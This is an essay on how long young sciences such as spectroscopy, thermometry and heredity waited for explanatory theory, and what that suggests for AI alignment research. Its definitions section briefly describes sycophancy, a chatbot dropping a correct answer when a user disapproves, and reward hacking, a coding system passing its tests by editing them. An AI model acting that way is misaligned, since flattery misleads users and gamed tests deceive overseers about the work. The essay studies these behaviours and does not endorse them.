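# How long young sciences waited for theory, and what AI alignment should expect

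## What it means for a phenomenon to wait for a theory

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Its researchers have described several misbehaviours that recur in systems from different developers, but they have no accepted theory of what causes them and no settled way of measuring them. Other sciences have been in this position. Physicists recorded dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight for about a century before anyone could explain them through the structure of the atom, and naturalists knew a good deal about family resemblance before they had a theory of heredity. Such cases are one of the few sources of evidence on how long alignment researchers may have to work without a theory. Using that evidence requires careful definitions, because people use "phenomenon", "theory" and "measurement"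 loosely, and the length of a wait depends on what these words mean.

### Four terms from alignment research

The word "alignment" is used loosely. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that subfields share the term but differ in motivation and scope. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats alignment as the core of AI safety, which also includes organisational processes and governance standards. In its narrow sense, alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

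Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to attempt this. People compare answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In a simple case, a chatbot gives a correct answer and withdraws it as soon as the user shows disapproval.

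Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward without doing what the designers intended, as when a coding system passes its tests by editing them. It was one of five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, that paper turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a technical research agenda.

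### From readings to theories

Sycophancy and reward hacking are phenomena in a sense from the philosophy of science. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes phenomena from data, and its main example is the melting point of lead. To find the melting point, an experimenter takes a series of thermometer readings, which differ slightly even with good equipment. The readings are the data, and the melting point, about 327 degrees Celsius, is the phenomenon. It need not match any of the readings.

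To estimate the melting point from the readings, the experimenter assumes that each reading equals the true value plus many small disturbances that are independent of one another, roughly equal in size, and as likely to push the reading up as down. The average of *n* readings is then a good estimate of the true value, and its standard error, which measures how far off it is likely to be, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The experimenter needs a modest theory of the experiment for this, but doesn't need a theory of lead.

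A theory of molecular structure might explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why one reading came out a little high, since that depended on the purity of the sample, the position of the sensor and how quickly the observer noticed the melting. Ioannis Votsis objects in *Making contact with observations* that a theory does entail the data once suitable auxiliary assumptions about the apparatus are added, and he uses the lead example as one of four test cases. The objection may well be right as a point of logic, but it makes little difference to how long a science waits for its theory, because no one thinks a science still lacks its theory just because a stray reading is unexplained.

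In alignment, a single flattering reply from a chatbot is one data point. It may result from the wording of the question, or from chance in how the chatbot picks its words, as much as from any lasting feature of the system. A theory would have to explain sycophancy, the general tendency for which many replies from many systems are evidence.

A catalogue is an organised record of phenomena that describes them without explaining them. Compiling one without a theory is difficult because it is hard to know which details are worth writing down. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on how sciences develop, describes how followers of Francis Bacon in the 17th century compiled "histories" of heat, colour, wind and mining. They listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated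 for theory to explain. They also left things out. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff, drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The bounce looked mechanical, so the compilers passed over one of the plainest signs of electrical repulsion. Whoever is now listing the odd behaviours of chatbots must face the same difficulty.

An empirical law goes a step beyond the catalogue because it is a rule or formula that both fits the observations and predicts new ones, though it doesn't explain why it holds. In 1802 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and John Dalton each reported that all gases expand by the same fraction of their starting volume when warmed by the same amount. Someone can use that rule to predict how an untested gas will expand without knowing what a gas is.

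Unlike an empirical law, an explanatory theory gives an account of what produces the phenomenon, and the empirical laws follow from that account. *What Makes a Mature Science*, by the pseudonymous Slime Mold Time Mold, argues that such a theory should name the entities at work, their properties and the rules by which they interact. Many supposed explanations only rename the effect, such as saying that people give more weight to recent events because of "recency bias", that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property, or that a chatbot agreed because it is sycophantic.

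A scientist can measure well and still settle on a bad theory. In the early 1600s the alchemist Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of soil and watered it for five years. By then the tree weighed about 169 pounds, and the soil had lost two ounces. This was strong evidence that the wood had not come from the soil. Van Helmont concluded that water had turned into wood, without considering the air.

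### When the clock starts and stops

In its basic form, the wait runs from the first careful report of a phenomenon to a theory that explains it. Two other dates often matter as much, the date of the empirical law and the date of uptake, when a research community begins to use the theory. A wait can be decades longer or shorter depending on which of these four dates are used to measure it.

Gases illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the wait began with the expansion law of 1802. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the behaviour of gases from the caloric theory, which held that heat is a material fluid. Let ρ be the density of a gas and *c* the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure is *P* = *K*₁ρ²*c*² and the temperature is *T* = *K*₂ρ*c*², where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. Together these give *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)ρ*T*. Density is inversely proportional to volume,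 so *P* = *KT*/*V*, and at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature. Laplace had therefore derived the empirical law from an account of what produces it, after a wait of 19 years.

The 1821 derivation relied on caloric, which does not exist. Physicists now explain the same law by the motion of molecules, an account that Rudolf Clausius gave a firm basis in 1857. Counting to that year, the wait was 55 years. A reader in 1821 could not have told from the derivation that the law still lacked a correct theory.

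The length of a wait also depends on which events we choose as its start and end. Gregor Mendel published his theory of heredity in 1866, but other scientists didn't take it up until 1900, so ending the wait at uptake rather than publication adds 34 years. For spectral lines, the wait for Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom was 99 years if we count from Joseph Fraunhofer's 1814 map of the lines, but 28 if we count from Johann Balmer's 1885 formula.

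Which end date to use depends on the question. The date of the theory suits someone asking how hard a puzzle was. The date of its uptake is usually better for someone planning research, because a theory that no one reads has no effect in practice. An engineer may not need to wait for either, since a reliable formula for predicting when a system will misbehave would be useful even if no one understood why it worked.

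### Why measurement often needs theory

It would be convenient if a science could settle its measurements first and look for explanations afterwards. The history of the thermometer is the best-known reason for thinking that it often cannot. Early makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between evenly. Instruments containing different liquids then gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, reproduces the comparison, in degrees Celsius:

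| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). In general, a scientist wants to measure a quantity *X*, such as temperature, that nobody can observe directly, and so infers it from something observable, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). Testing that law would require values of both *X* and *Y*, but the scientist has only the values of *Y*.

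In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he reasoned must settle at the halfway temperature, 40 on his 80-degree scale. In such a test a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was the most accurate. His reasoning depended on water needing the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Dalton, who held a different version of the caloric theory, argued in 1808 that this was false and that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's version, of 1803, implied that they were cooler. De Luc could not justify his choice of thermometer without a theory of heat, which itself had to be tested with a thermometer.

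Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing thermometers in a way that didn't depend on knowing what temperature is. He reasoned that instruments of the same type should give the same reading in the same circumstances. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability". When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

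Comparability can only rule instruments out, because two types of thermometer might each pass the test and still give different readings. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with another gas drifted almost 3 degrees from the air thermometer. Theory later provided a better reason to trust gases. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that ideal-gas theory relates the behaviour of a gas linearly to absolute temperature.

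Chang thinks progress is possible despite the circle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarizes his account, people first ordered things roughly from hot to cold. Thermoscopes, which register changes in heat without a numbered scale, made the ordering more precise, and thermometers refined it further. Each round kept most of the existing standard while correcting part of it. Better standards allowed sharper tests of theory, which in turn led to better standards. Chang calls such a round "epistemic iteration". The process works, but 75 years passed between De Luc's mixtures and Regnault's published results.

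Psychologists face a similar circularity when they try to measure anxiety or intelligence. They call the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after its construct validity. One way they check for it is to see whether different procedures for measuring the same property give consistent results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that even when a set of answers fits a statistical model well, the fit does not settle what the questionnaire measures. To infer an AI's tendency toward sycophancy from a test score, researchers need a law relating the two, just as they needed one to infer temperature from the height of mercury.

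Kuhn had made a stronger claim in a 1961 paper on measurement in physics. The road from scientific law to scientific measurement, he wrote, "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction". In his example from chemistry, Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in whole-number proportions, and some of the best measurements of the time conflicted with it. Chemists who accepted the theory used it to find faults in their techniques, and the measurements improved. Kuhn even spoke of self-fulfilling prophecies in the physical sciences. But as Bloor (2016) notes in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, Kuhn thought theory had to come before refined measurement, not before experiment in general.

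Even when chemists correct their measurements by the theory, some results can still count against it. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, reconstructs Kuhn's explanation. He held that no experiment gives quite the expected number, so scientists settle for "reasonable agreement". The standard varies enormously, from agreement in the first six or eight digits in spectroscopy to agreement within a factor of ten in the theory of stellar magnitudes. Most discrepancies disappear as experimenters come to understand their apparatus, but one that survives all the usual efforts to remove it becomes a serious problem for the theory.

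Regnault's work fits poorly with a strict reading of Kuhn. On Chang's account, he improved the measurement of temperature without relying on any theory of heat, which suggests that Kuhn was right to say "rarely" rather than "never". Still, Regnault achieved consistency among instruments without settling what they were measuring. An alignment researcher in the same situation should find it easier to show that a test is bad than that it is good.

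### Life before a first paradigm

In alignment, Kuhn comes up mostly in connection with what people now call the pre-paradigmatic stage, the period before a field has its first paradigm. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a paradigm is an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Until a field has one, it lacks shared concepts, methods and a standard for what counts as a solved problem.

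Electricity in the early 18th century is Kuhn's fullest example. There were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and friction to be fundamental and put off studying conduction. Another gave attraction and repulsion equal standing. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining many known cases of attraction and repulsion. Yet the fluid idea led experimenters to try to bottle electricity, which resulted in the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win over the field, although he never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. So a first paradigm can grow out of a partly mistaken school and leave known facts unexplained. Kuhn also noted that the study of heredity had acquired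 its first paradigm only recently, and he left open whether parts of social science had one.

Dovetail is a group working on agent foundations, the search for basic concepts to describe agents. Its short explainer *Pre-paradigmatic* reports that both this specialty and alignment as a whole are often called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. But Dovetail maintains that they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. If so, alignment has the beginnings of a catalogue of phenomena, and its wait for a theory has begun.

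Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this diagnosis but rejects an obvious remedy, which is to seek a single paradigm for the field. Paradigms in the natural sciences formed around phenomena such as electricity, whereas alignment tries to solve a practical problem, how to make AIs well-behaved. Shimi sees two ways to force alignment into one paradigm. Researchers could work only on understanding one abstraction, such as agency, but paradigms take decades to mature even in the best cases, and powerful AI may arrive sooner. Or they could settle now what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean, and risk solving the wrong problem. Shimi would prefer several paradigms at once, with some researchers clarifying those two terms while others work on solutions and state which meanings they assume.

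This is a sensible objection to putting all of a field's effort in one place, but it doesn't count against expecting a long wait, since it rests partly on past sciences having been slow. We also can't infer the length of the wait from the label "pre-paradigmatic", because Kuhn described that stage from case histories and gave no rule for how long it lasts.

### The argument from history

The length of the wait matters because people want to use alignment research to show that AI systems are safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that this requires far stronger evidence than an ordinary machine-learning benchmark provides, organised as a "safety case", a structured argument that the system will not cause unacceptable harm. If Kuhn was even roughly right, measurements good enough to supply that evidence tend to come after theory, so a long wait for theory would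 also delay trustworthy assurance.

The case for pessimism then runs as follows:

1. Young sciences wait decades for explanatory theories of their main phenomena.
2. Alignment is such a science. It has phenomena, sycophancy and reward hacking among them, and no accepted theory of what produces them.
3. Nothing relevant to the length of the wait sets alignment apart from the older sciences.
4. So alignment researchers should expect to wait decades.

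Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The famous cases may be famous partly because they were slow, which would undermine the claim about young sciences in general. Some alignment phenomena may already have the beginnings of a theory. The third premise is a strong assumption, because De Luc could not directly observe the inner workings of heat, while researchers can copy a neural network, rerun it under altered conditions and read every number it contains. They can also use other AI systems to work on the problem.

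## How spectroscopy went from dark lines in sunlight to the atom

Spectroscopy is the study of light by spreading it into its colours. Chemists and astronomers had found many uses for the dark lines in sunlight long before Niels Bohr explained how atoms produce them, and most of the ideas Bohr needed came from people studying something else.

### A map of the lines

In 1802 the English chemist William Wollaston saw several dark lines when he looked at a narrow beam of light through a prism, and he thought some of them were boundaries between the colours. Dutta Roy (2025) notes in *The origin of the dark bands found in the Solar Spectra* that other light sources gave different divisions, which Wollaston could not explain. His work was only qualitative, according to the magazine Spectroscopy (2010), so 1802 is a doubtful date for the first careful report.

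Joseph Fraunhofer, a Bavarian optician, wanted to measure how strongly different kinds of glass bend each colour, but the colours shade into one another, so he had no definite point to measure. In the light of flames he found a sharp streak between red and green that could serve as a marker. In 1814 he looked for the same streak in sunlight, using a flint-glass prism and the telescope of a theodolite, a surveyor's instrument for measuring angles. He saw "almost countless" dark lines instead. *A Century of Spectrum Analysis* gives much of the credit to his prisms and lenses, which were among the best of the time.

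Fraunhofer's map labels the strongest lines with letters, and his counts between B and H add up to 574. The lines stayed at the same colours whatever substance he used to bend the light, so they were a property of the light, not the glass. Venus showed the same lines as the Sun, while the star Sirius showed different ones.

The followers of Francis Bacon had struggled to decide which details of heat or wind to write down. Fraunhofer had an easier task, because the most important fact about a spectral line is its position, which is a single number.

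### Using the lines without understanding them

Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen, in *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860), linked the lines to chemical elements. They melted a bead of a metal's salt onto a platinum wire, held it in the hot, faint flame of Bunsen's burner and looked at the light through a prism. Each metal gave its own set of bright lines. When they tried other compounds of the same metals, in flames of very different temperatures, the lines stayed in the same positions. A chemist who saw the lines of sodium could therefore conclude that sodium was present, whatever compound it was in.

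The test was extremely sensitive. Bunsen and Kirchhoff exploded 3 milligrams of sodium chlorate mixed with milk sugar in one corner of a 60-cubic-metre room. Within minutes a flame in the far corner showed a strong sodium line, though by their calculation the air contained no more than one part in 20 million of sodium by weight. In mineral water they found two blue lines that matched no known metal, and so discovered caesium. They found rubidium the same way in 1861, and Dutta Roy lists thallium, indium and gallium among the elements the method later revealed.

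Kirchhoff also worked out why the lines in sunlight are dark. A glowing gas absorbs the same colours it emits, so its bright lines turn dark when a strong enough source with a continuous spectrum shines through it. When full sunlight passed through a flame containing lithium, the red lithium line turned black. The dark lines in sunlight must then come from gases in the Sun's atmosphere, and chemists could identify those gases by matching the lines to bright ones in the laboratory. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line at the edge of the Sun that matched nothing known on Earth. Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new element, helium, and William Ramsay found it in a mineral in 1895.

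Also in 1868, the astronomer William Huggins reported that a hydrogen line in the light of Sirius was shifted by about 1 Å (10⁻¹⁰ metres) from its wavelength in the laboratory, and he used the shift to calculate how fast the star was moving away. The speed he calculated was badly wrong, but the method became standard.

None of these people knew why sodium produces its particular lines. They needed to know only that sodium always produces them and that nothing else does. A catalogue of chatbot misbehaviours could be useful in the same way, for example to recognise a known fault in a new model, but only if its entries were about as dependable as the sodium lines. It is also hard to tell in advance which uses will work. Kirchhoff and Bunsen, for example, suggested watching the sodium line daily to learn whether salt in the air was connected with the spread of epidemics.

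### Balmer's formula

Chemical analysis required only that people could tell one line from another. Finding a law relating the lines required much more precise wavelength measurements, which the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström supplied in 1868. His work qualifies Kuhn's claim that refined measurement comes after theory, because he needed a theory of light waves to measure wavelengths but not a theory of the atoms that emitted the light.

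Several people had already tried and failed to find a formula for the lines of hydrogen, according to Thomsen, when a colleague persuaded Johann Balmer, a mathematics teacher in Basel, to attempt it. Hydrogen has four prominent visible lines. In his paper of 1885 Balmer showed that Ångström's wavelengths for them were very nearly 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 3645.6 Å. These fractions look irregular until one multiplies the top and bottom of the second and fourth by 4. They then become 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32. The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So

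wavelength = 3645.6 Å × *m*²/(*m*² − 4), with *m* = 3, 4, 5, 6.

| *m* | Fraction | Formula (Å) | Ångström's value (Å) | Difference (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | −0.1 |

The largest error is about one part in 40,000, but Balmer had used these four wavelengths to find the formula, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The next line, *m* = 7, was a better test. The formula puts it at 3969.65 Å, but Balmer knew of no such line and thought the formula might not hold generally. His colleague then told him that Hermann Vogel and Huggins had measured many more hydrogen lines, in the laboratory and in the light of white stars. Vogel had found one at 3969 Å, and the lines for *m* = 8 to 11 were all within 3 Å of the formula's values.

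Balmer also compared the wavelengths that different observers had measured for the same lines. The measurements differed by as much as 6 Å, but he could make one observer's values agree with another's by rescaling them slightly. The ratios between the wavelengths were more reliable than the wavelengths themselves, and his formula depended mainly on the ratios.

The formula implied that the lines crowd together toward 3645.6 Å and never pass it. It did not explain the whole numbers or the constant. Balmer asked whether other elements had their own constants. He also noted that the formula did not apply to hydrogen's second, far more crowded spectrum, which physicists now attribute to hydrogen molecules.

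Balmer's attempt to extend the formula failed. He guessed that he could replace the 4, which is 2², with 3² or 4² and keep 3645.6 the same. With 3² and *m* = 4, the formula predicts a line at about 8,330 Å, but the real line, in a series that Friedrich Paschen observed in 1908, is near 18,750 Å.

Johannes Rydberg, a Swedish physicist, found a form that extends correctly. He had been looking for a formula to cover all the elements, as *Mathematics and Atomic Structure II* explains, and he recast it after reading Balmer. He worked with the wavenumber, which is 1 divided by the wavelength. Written that way, Balmer's formula becomes a subtraction:

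1/wavelength = *R* × (1/2² − 1/*m*²), where *R* = 4/(3645.6 Å), or about 109,721 per centimetre.

For the visible lines, this formula is equivalent to Balmer's, but replacing the 2 with a 3 also gives the correct positions of Paschen's lines. Balmer could not tell from his data which parts of the formula to hold fixed, and two versions of an empirical law that agree on every known case can disagree badly on new ones. Rydberg also found that other elements needed corrections to the whole numbers but shared the same *R*, which suggested that the constant related to atoms in general.

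### Where the missing ideas came from

For 28 years nobody could explain the constant, and few physicists expected spectra to lead to a theory of the atom. Bohr recalled that people found spectra marvellous but saw no way to make progress there (Today in Science History, *Niels Bohr Quotes on Atom*). He compared spectra to the colours of a butterfly's wing, which are also very regular but which nobody thought of using as a foundation for biology.

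Bohr had worked on the same assumption. According to *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom* (Heilbron, 2013), Bohr began in 1912 with a model of the atom that did not deal with spectra. On 31 January 1913 he wrote to Ernest Rutherford, in whose Manchester laboratory he had worked, that he was not calculating the visible lines. Soon afterwards the spectroscopist Hans Hansen asked him how his atom accounted for them. Bohr replied that the formulas seemed too complicated, and Hansen pointed him to Balmer's formula. It made sense to Bohr at once when written as a difference between two terms, and by March he had sent Rutherford a paper.

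Bohr's memory of these events was imperfect. *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026) reports that Bohr told interviewers in 1962 that he could not have done significant work on atomic models without Balmer's formula. Documents that surfaced later showed that he had a quantised model of the atom before he took any interest in spectral lines, which makes the outside influences look stronger.

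The model had three main ingredients. J. J. Thomson had identified the electron in 1897 through work on cathode rays. Max Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900 to explain the radiation of hot bodies, assuming that energy comes in packets of size *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. Rutherford had proposed the nucleus in 1911 to explain why some alpha particles fired at thin metal sheets bounce off at large angles. Bohr built on the work on heat radiation and alpha particles in a December 1913 lecture, *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen* (Bohr, 1914), and conceded that explaining the spectrum from such a simple atom had at first looked "completely hopeless".

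Spectroscopists contributed to these ideas. Planck's problem came from Kirchhoff's work on how bodies emit and absorb light. In 1897 Pieter Zeeman reported that a magnet broadens the lines of sodium, which Hendrik Lorentz explained by charged particles vibrating inside atoms. But recording more lines and measuring their wavelengths more precisely would not have led to the discovery of the nucleus.

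### Bohr's derivation of the constant

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, pictured hydrogen as one electron, with charge −*e* and mass *M*, circling a nucleus of charge +*e*. Let *W* be the energy needed to pull the electron free, and *ω* the number of times it goes round each second. Ordinary mechanics connects the two:

*ω* = (√2/π) × *W*^(3/2) / (*e*²√*M*).

This permits an orbit of any size. Ordinary electrodynamics creates a worse problem, since a circling electron should radiate continuously and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that in certain "stationary" orbits it does not, and he used Planck's constant to pick them out:

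*W* = *nhω*/2, with *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

He had only a loose argument for the factor of one half. An electron captured from far away starts with a frequency of revolution of 0 and ends with *ω*, so he supposed that it radiates at the average of the two. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for *W* gives

*W* = 2π²*Me*⁴/(*n*²*h*²).

When the electron drops from orbit *n* to orbit 2, the atom loses the difference between two such energies. Bohr assumed that this energy leaves as light of a single frequency *ν*, and that it equals *hν*. Dividing by *h* gives

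*ν* = (2π²*Me*⁴/*h*³) × (1/2² − 1/*n*²).

Frequency is the speed of light divided by the wavelength, so this is Balmer's formula, with *n* in place of *m*. Balmer had to fit his constant to the data, whereas Bohr's contains only the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in other experiments.

The factor in front comes to 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second with the values of the day, in the centimetre-gram-second units that Bohr used (*e* = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, *e*/*M* = 5.31 × 10¹⁷, *h* = 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷). This was about 6 percent below the observed value of 3.290 × 10¹⁵. Bohr correctly blamed errors in the measured constants, and modern values give 3.29 × 10¹⁵. He obtained the mass from *e*/*M*, so *e* enters the result to the fifth power, and an error of 1 percent in *e* alone shifts the answer by 5 percent.

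Bohr's six percent error was large next to Balmer's one part in 40,000, and John Nicholson, a mathematician with a rival theory, had done much better. He had matched ten unexplained lines from nebulae to one part in 10,000, and fourteen from the Sun's outer atmosphere to one part in 1,000. But his atoms belonged to elements such as "nebulium" and "protofluorine", which do not exist. Anyone who judged the two theories by closeness of fit would have chosen the wrong one. Bohr's theory yielded Balmer's law, which Nicholson's could not, and it had no constant that Bohr could adjust to fit the lines.

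Bohr's theory also accounted for lines that he had not set out to explain. Williamina Fleming had discovered a series of them in the star ζ Puppis, and in 1912 Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube of mixed hydrogen and helium. Astronomers generally credited them to hydrogen, but Bohr assigned them to helium atoms that had lost one electron. Such an atom is like hydrogen with twice the nuclear charge, which makes the constant four times as large. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr’s model* recounts how Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, but it moves slightly as the electron circles, and hydrogen's light nucleus moves more than helium's. Correcting for this motion gave a ratio of 4.00163. When Albert Einstein heard of the result, he called it "an enormous achievement".

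So the catalogue contained a mistake that better measurement alone might not have exposed, because the lines fitted a hydrogen-like formula well. A list of AI misbehaviours may contain similar mistakes, such as a single name that covers two different causes, or two names for behaviours that share a cause.

Despite early hopes, Bohr's theory failed to explain chemistry on a purely physical basis (*Niels Bohr between physics and chemistry*, Physics Today). Quantum mechanics replaced it between 1925 and 1927 and did away with definite orbits. In AIP's 1962 interview *Niels Bohr*, he said that the newer theory happens to give the same results for a single electron, which was why physicists had believed the old one for so long. Like Laplace with caloric, Bohr had derived a correct law from a picture that physicists later gave up.

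### How long the wait was

The table gives the wait in years under different choices of dates. It dates quantum mechanics to 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger derived hydrogen's energy levels from his wave equation.

| Counting from | To Kirchhoff and Bunsen (1860) | To Bohr (1913) | To quantum mechanics (1926) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollaston's lines (1802) | 58 | 111 | 124 |
| Fraunhofer's map (1814) | 46 | 99 | 112 |
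| Kirchhoff and Bunsen (1860) | – | 53 | 66 |
| Balmer's formula (1885) | – | 28 | 41 |

The column for 1860 covers a narrower question than the others, which is where the dark lines come from. The answer was enough of an explanation for a chemist. If we don't count Bohr's theory as an explanation, because quantum mechanics replaced it, the wait from Fraunhofer's map grows from 99 years to 112.

Counting from 1911, when Rutherford proposed the nucleus, may tell us more about how hard the problem was. Bohr had his theory two years later. Most of the 99 years passed before anyone had all the ingredients, and combining them was then quick. Such a wait is hard to forecast from inside the field, because a spectroscopist in 1890 could not have known that a theory would need the nucleus, let alone when someone would discover it.

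Scientists who expect a long wait for a theory may be slow to notice when it arrives, as some physicists were with Bohr's. Fowler and Einstein responded within months. But James Franck and Gustav Hertz did not mention Bohr in their paper on the 1914 experiments that later became famous as the first confirmation of his theory. Franck told his interviewers that he first read Bohr's work in hospital in 1916. In a recollection quoted by Today in Science History, he said the Berlin colloquium never discussed it because physicists there were so sure nobody could yet understand spectral lines that they assumed a paper claiming to do so was probably wrong.

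### What one case can prove

The single case of spectroscopy is enough to show that a field can do useful work before it has a theory, and that a catalogue can go unexplained for decades without being a dead end. It also shows that the decisive ideas can come from outside the field, as X-ray diffraction later did for crystallographers.

The spectroscopy case can't tell us how long such waits usually last, because historians retell it for its success and don't retell the cases where a pattern led nowhere. Bohr's butterfly remark is amusing only because it turned out to be wrong about spectra. In 1900 a sensible physicist could have said the same about many other regularities and been right about nearly all of them.

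The case also doesn't prove that collecting more lines brought the theory closer. Fraunhofer's 574 lines were of little direct use to Bohr, who needed the spectrum of the simplest element in a convenient form. Balmer's formula seems to have saved him time, since he went from ignoring spectra to a finished paper in about two months. But the formula was published 26 years before Rutherford proposed the nucleus, and it could not have led anyone to Bohr's theory until then.

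Spectroscopists also benefited from studying hydrogen, which is the same on Earth as in Sirius and has not changed since 1814, so measurements from different decades could all bear on one theory. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and an observation about one model may not hold for the next. Hydrogen was also simple enough for Bohr to work out on paper. It is unclear whether sycophancy in AI models has a comparably simple case.

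## Why a theory of heredity published in 1866 was taken up only in 1900

Niels Bohr's theory of the atom won Einstein's praise within months. Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity took much longer to catch on. Mendel, a friar and schoolteacher in Brünn (now Brno, in the Czech Republic), published an explanation in 1866 of how pea plants pass on their traits, but biologists only began to use it 34 years later.

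### What breeders and botanists had recorded

In 1799 the English horticulturist Thomas Andrew Knight described crosses between varieties of garden pea in *An Account of Some Experiments on the Fecundation of Vegetables*. He wanted better apples, but apple trees take years to fruit, so he tried his methods on peas. When he put pollen from a purple-flowered pea on a white-flowered one, all the offspring were coloured. When he tried to remove the colour by further crossing, some of the plants had white flowers again, and he also obtained many new kinds of pea. The results were the same whichever variety supplied the pollen.

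Knight had therefore seen the main facts that Mendel would explain: a uniform first generation, the return of a lost trait, and great variety after that. But he never reported how many plants were white. He wrote only of a stronger tendency toward purple, a remark that Darwin copied into his reading notes.

The German botanist Carl Friedrich von Gärtner crossed plants on a much larger scale, usually from separate species. He found that a hybrid generally falls between its parents or close to one of them, and that a few of its offspring revert toward a parent. He also turned one species into another by repeatedly fertilising hybrids with pollen from the second species. Some conversions took three rounds and others five or six. Gärtner attributed the difference to the species' differing "vigour".

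In France, Charles Naudin published results on hybrids in 1864. *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics* (Opitz, Pavone and Corsello, 2016) describes them as close to Mendel's in essence. Darwin heard of Naudin's results from the botanist Joseph Hooker and doubted they would hold up. He thought the return of hybrids to their parents' form was part of a wider law, by which crossing brings back the traits of remote ancestors.

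Mendel explained in his paper (read here in Abbott and Fairbanks's 2016 translation, *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*) why such records had yielded no law. Gärtner compared whole plants, and he admitted that deciding which parent a plant resembled more was often a matter of the observer's opinion. Mendel's theory also implies that if two species differ in seven traits, their hybrids can have 3⁷ = 2,187 types of offspring, and it takes 4⁷ = 16,384 plants to show them all in their proper proportions. A botanist who raised 100 or 200 plants saw a small and haphazard selection of these types.

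Outward resemblance could also mislead observers about how much each parent had contributed. Suppose the parents differ in three traits, and the hybrids resemble one parent in all three. Of every 64 offspring of these hybrids, on average 54 will look exactly like that parent or differ from it in only one trait, even though both parents contributed equally.

### Counting peas

Mendel bought 34 varieties of pea, grew them for two years to check that each bred true, meaning that its offspring were always like itself, and kept 22. He then chose seven traits that came in two clear forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds, and left out traits that differed only by "more or less". Pea flowers fertilise themselves inside a closed bud, so stray pollen was rarely a problem. To make a cross, Mendel opened the bud early, removed the stamens and dusted the stigma with pollen from the other variety. He kept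 some plants in a greenhouse as a check on interference by insects.

In every cross, all the hybrids resembled one parent. Mendel called the form that appeared in them dominant and the one that disappeared recessive. He let the hybrids fertilise themselves and counted their offspring. In the experiment on seed shape, 253 hybrids produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The ratios for the other traits were similar.

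| Trait | Dominant | Recessive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed shape | 5,474 round | 1,850 wrinkled | 2.96 |
| Seed colour | 6,022 yellow | 2,001 green | 3.01 |
| Flower colour | 705 violet-red | 224 white | 3.15 |
| Pod shape | 882 inflated | 299 constricted | 2.95 |
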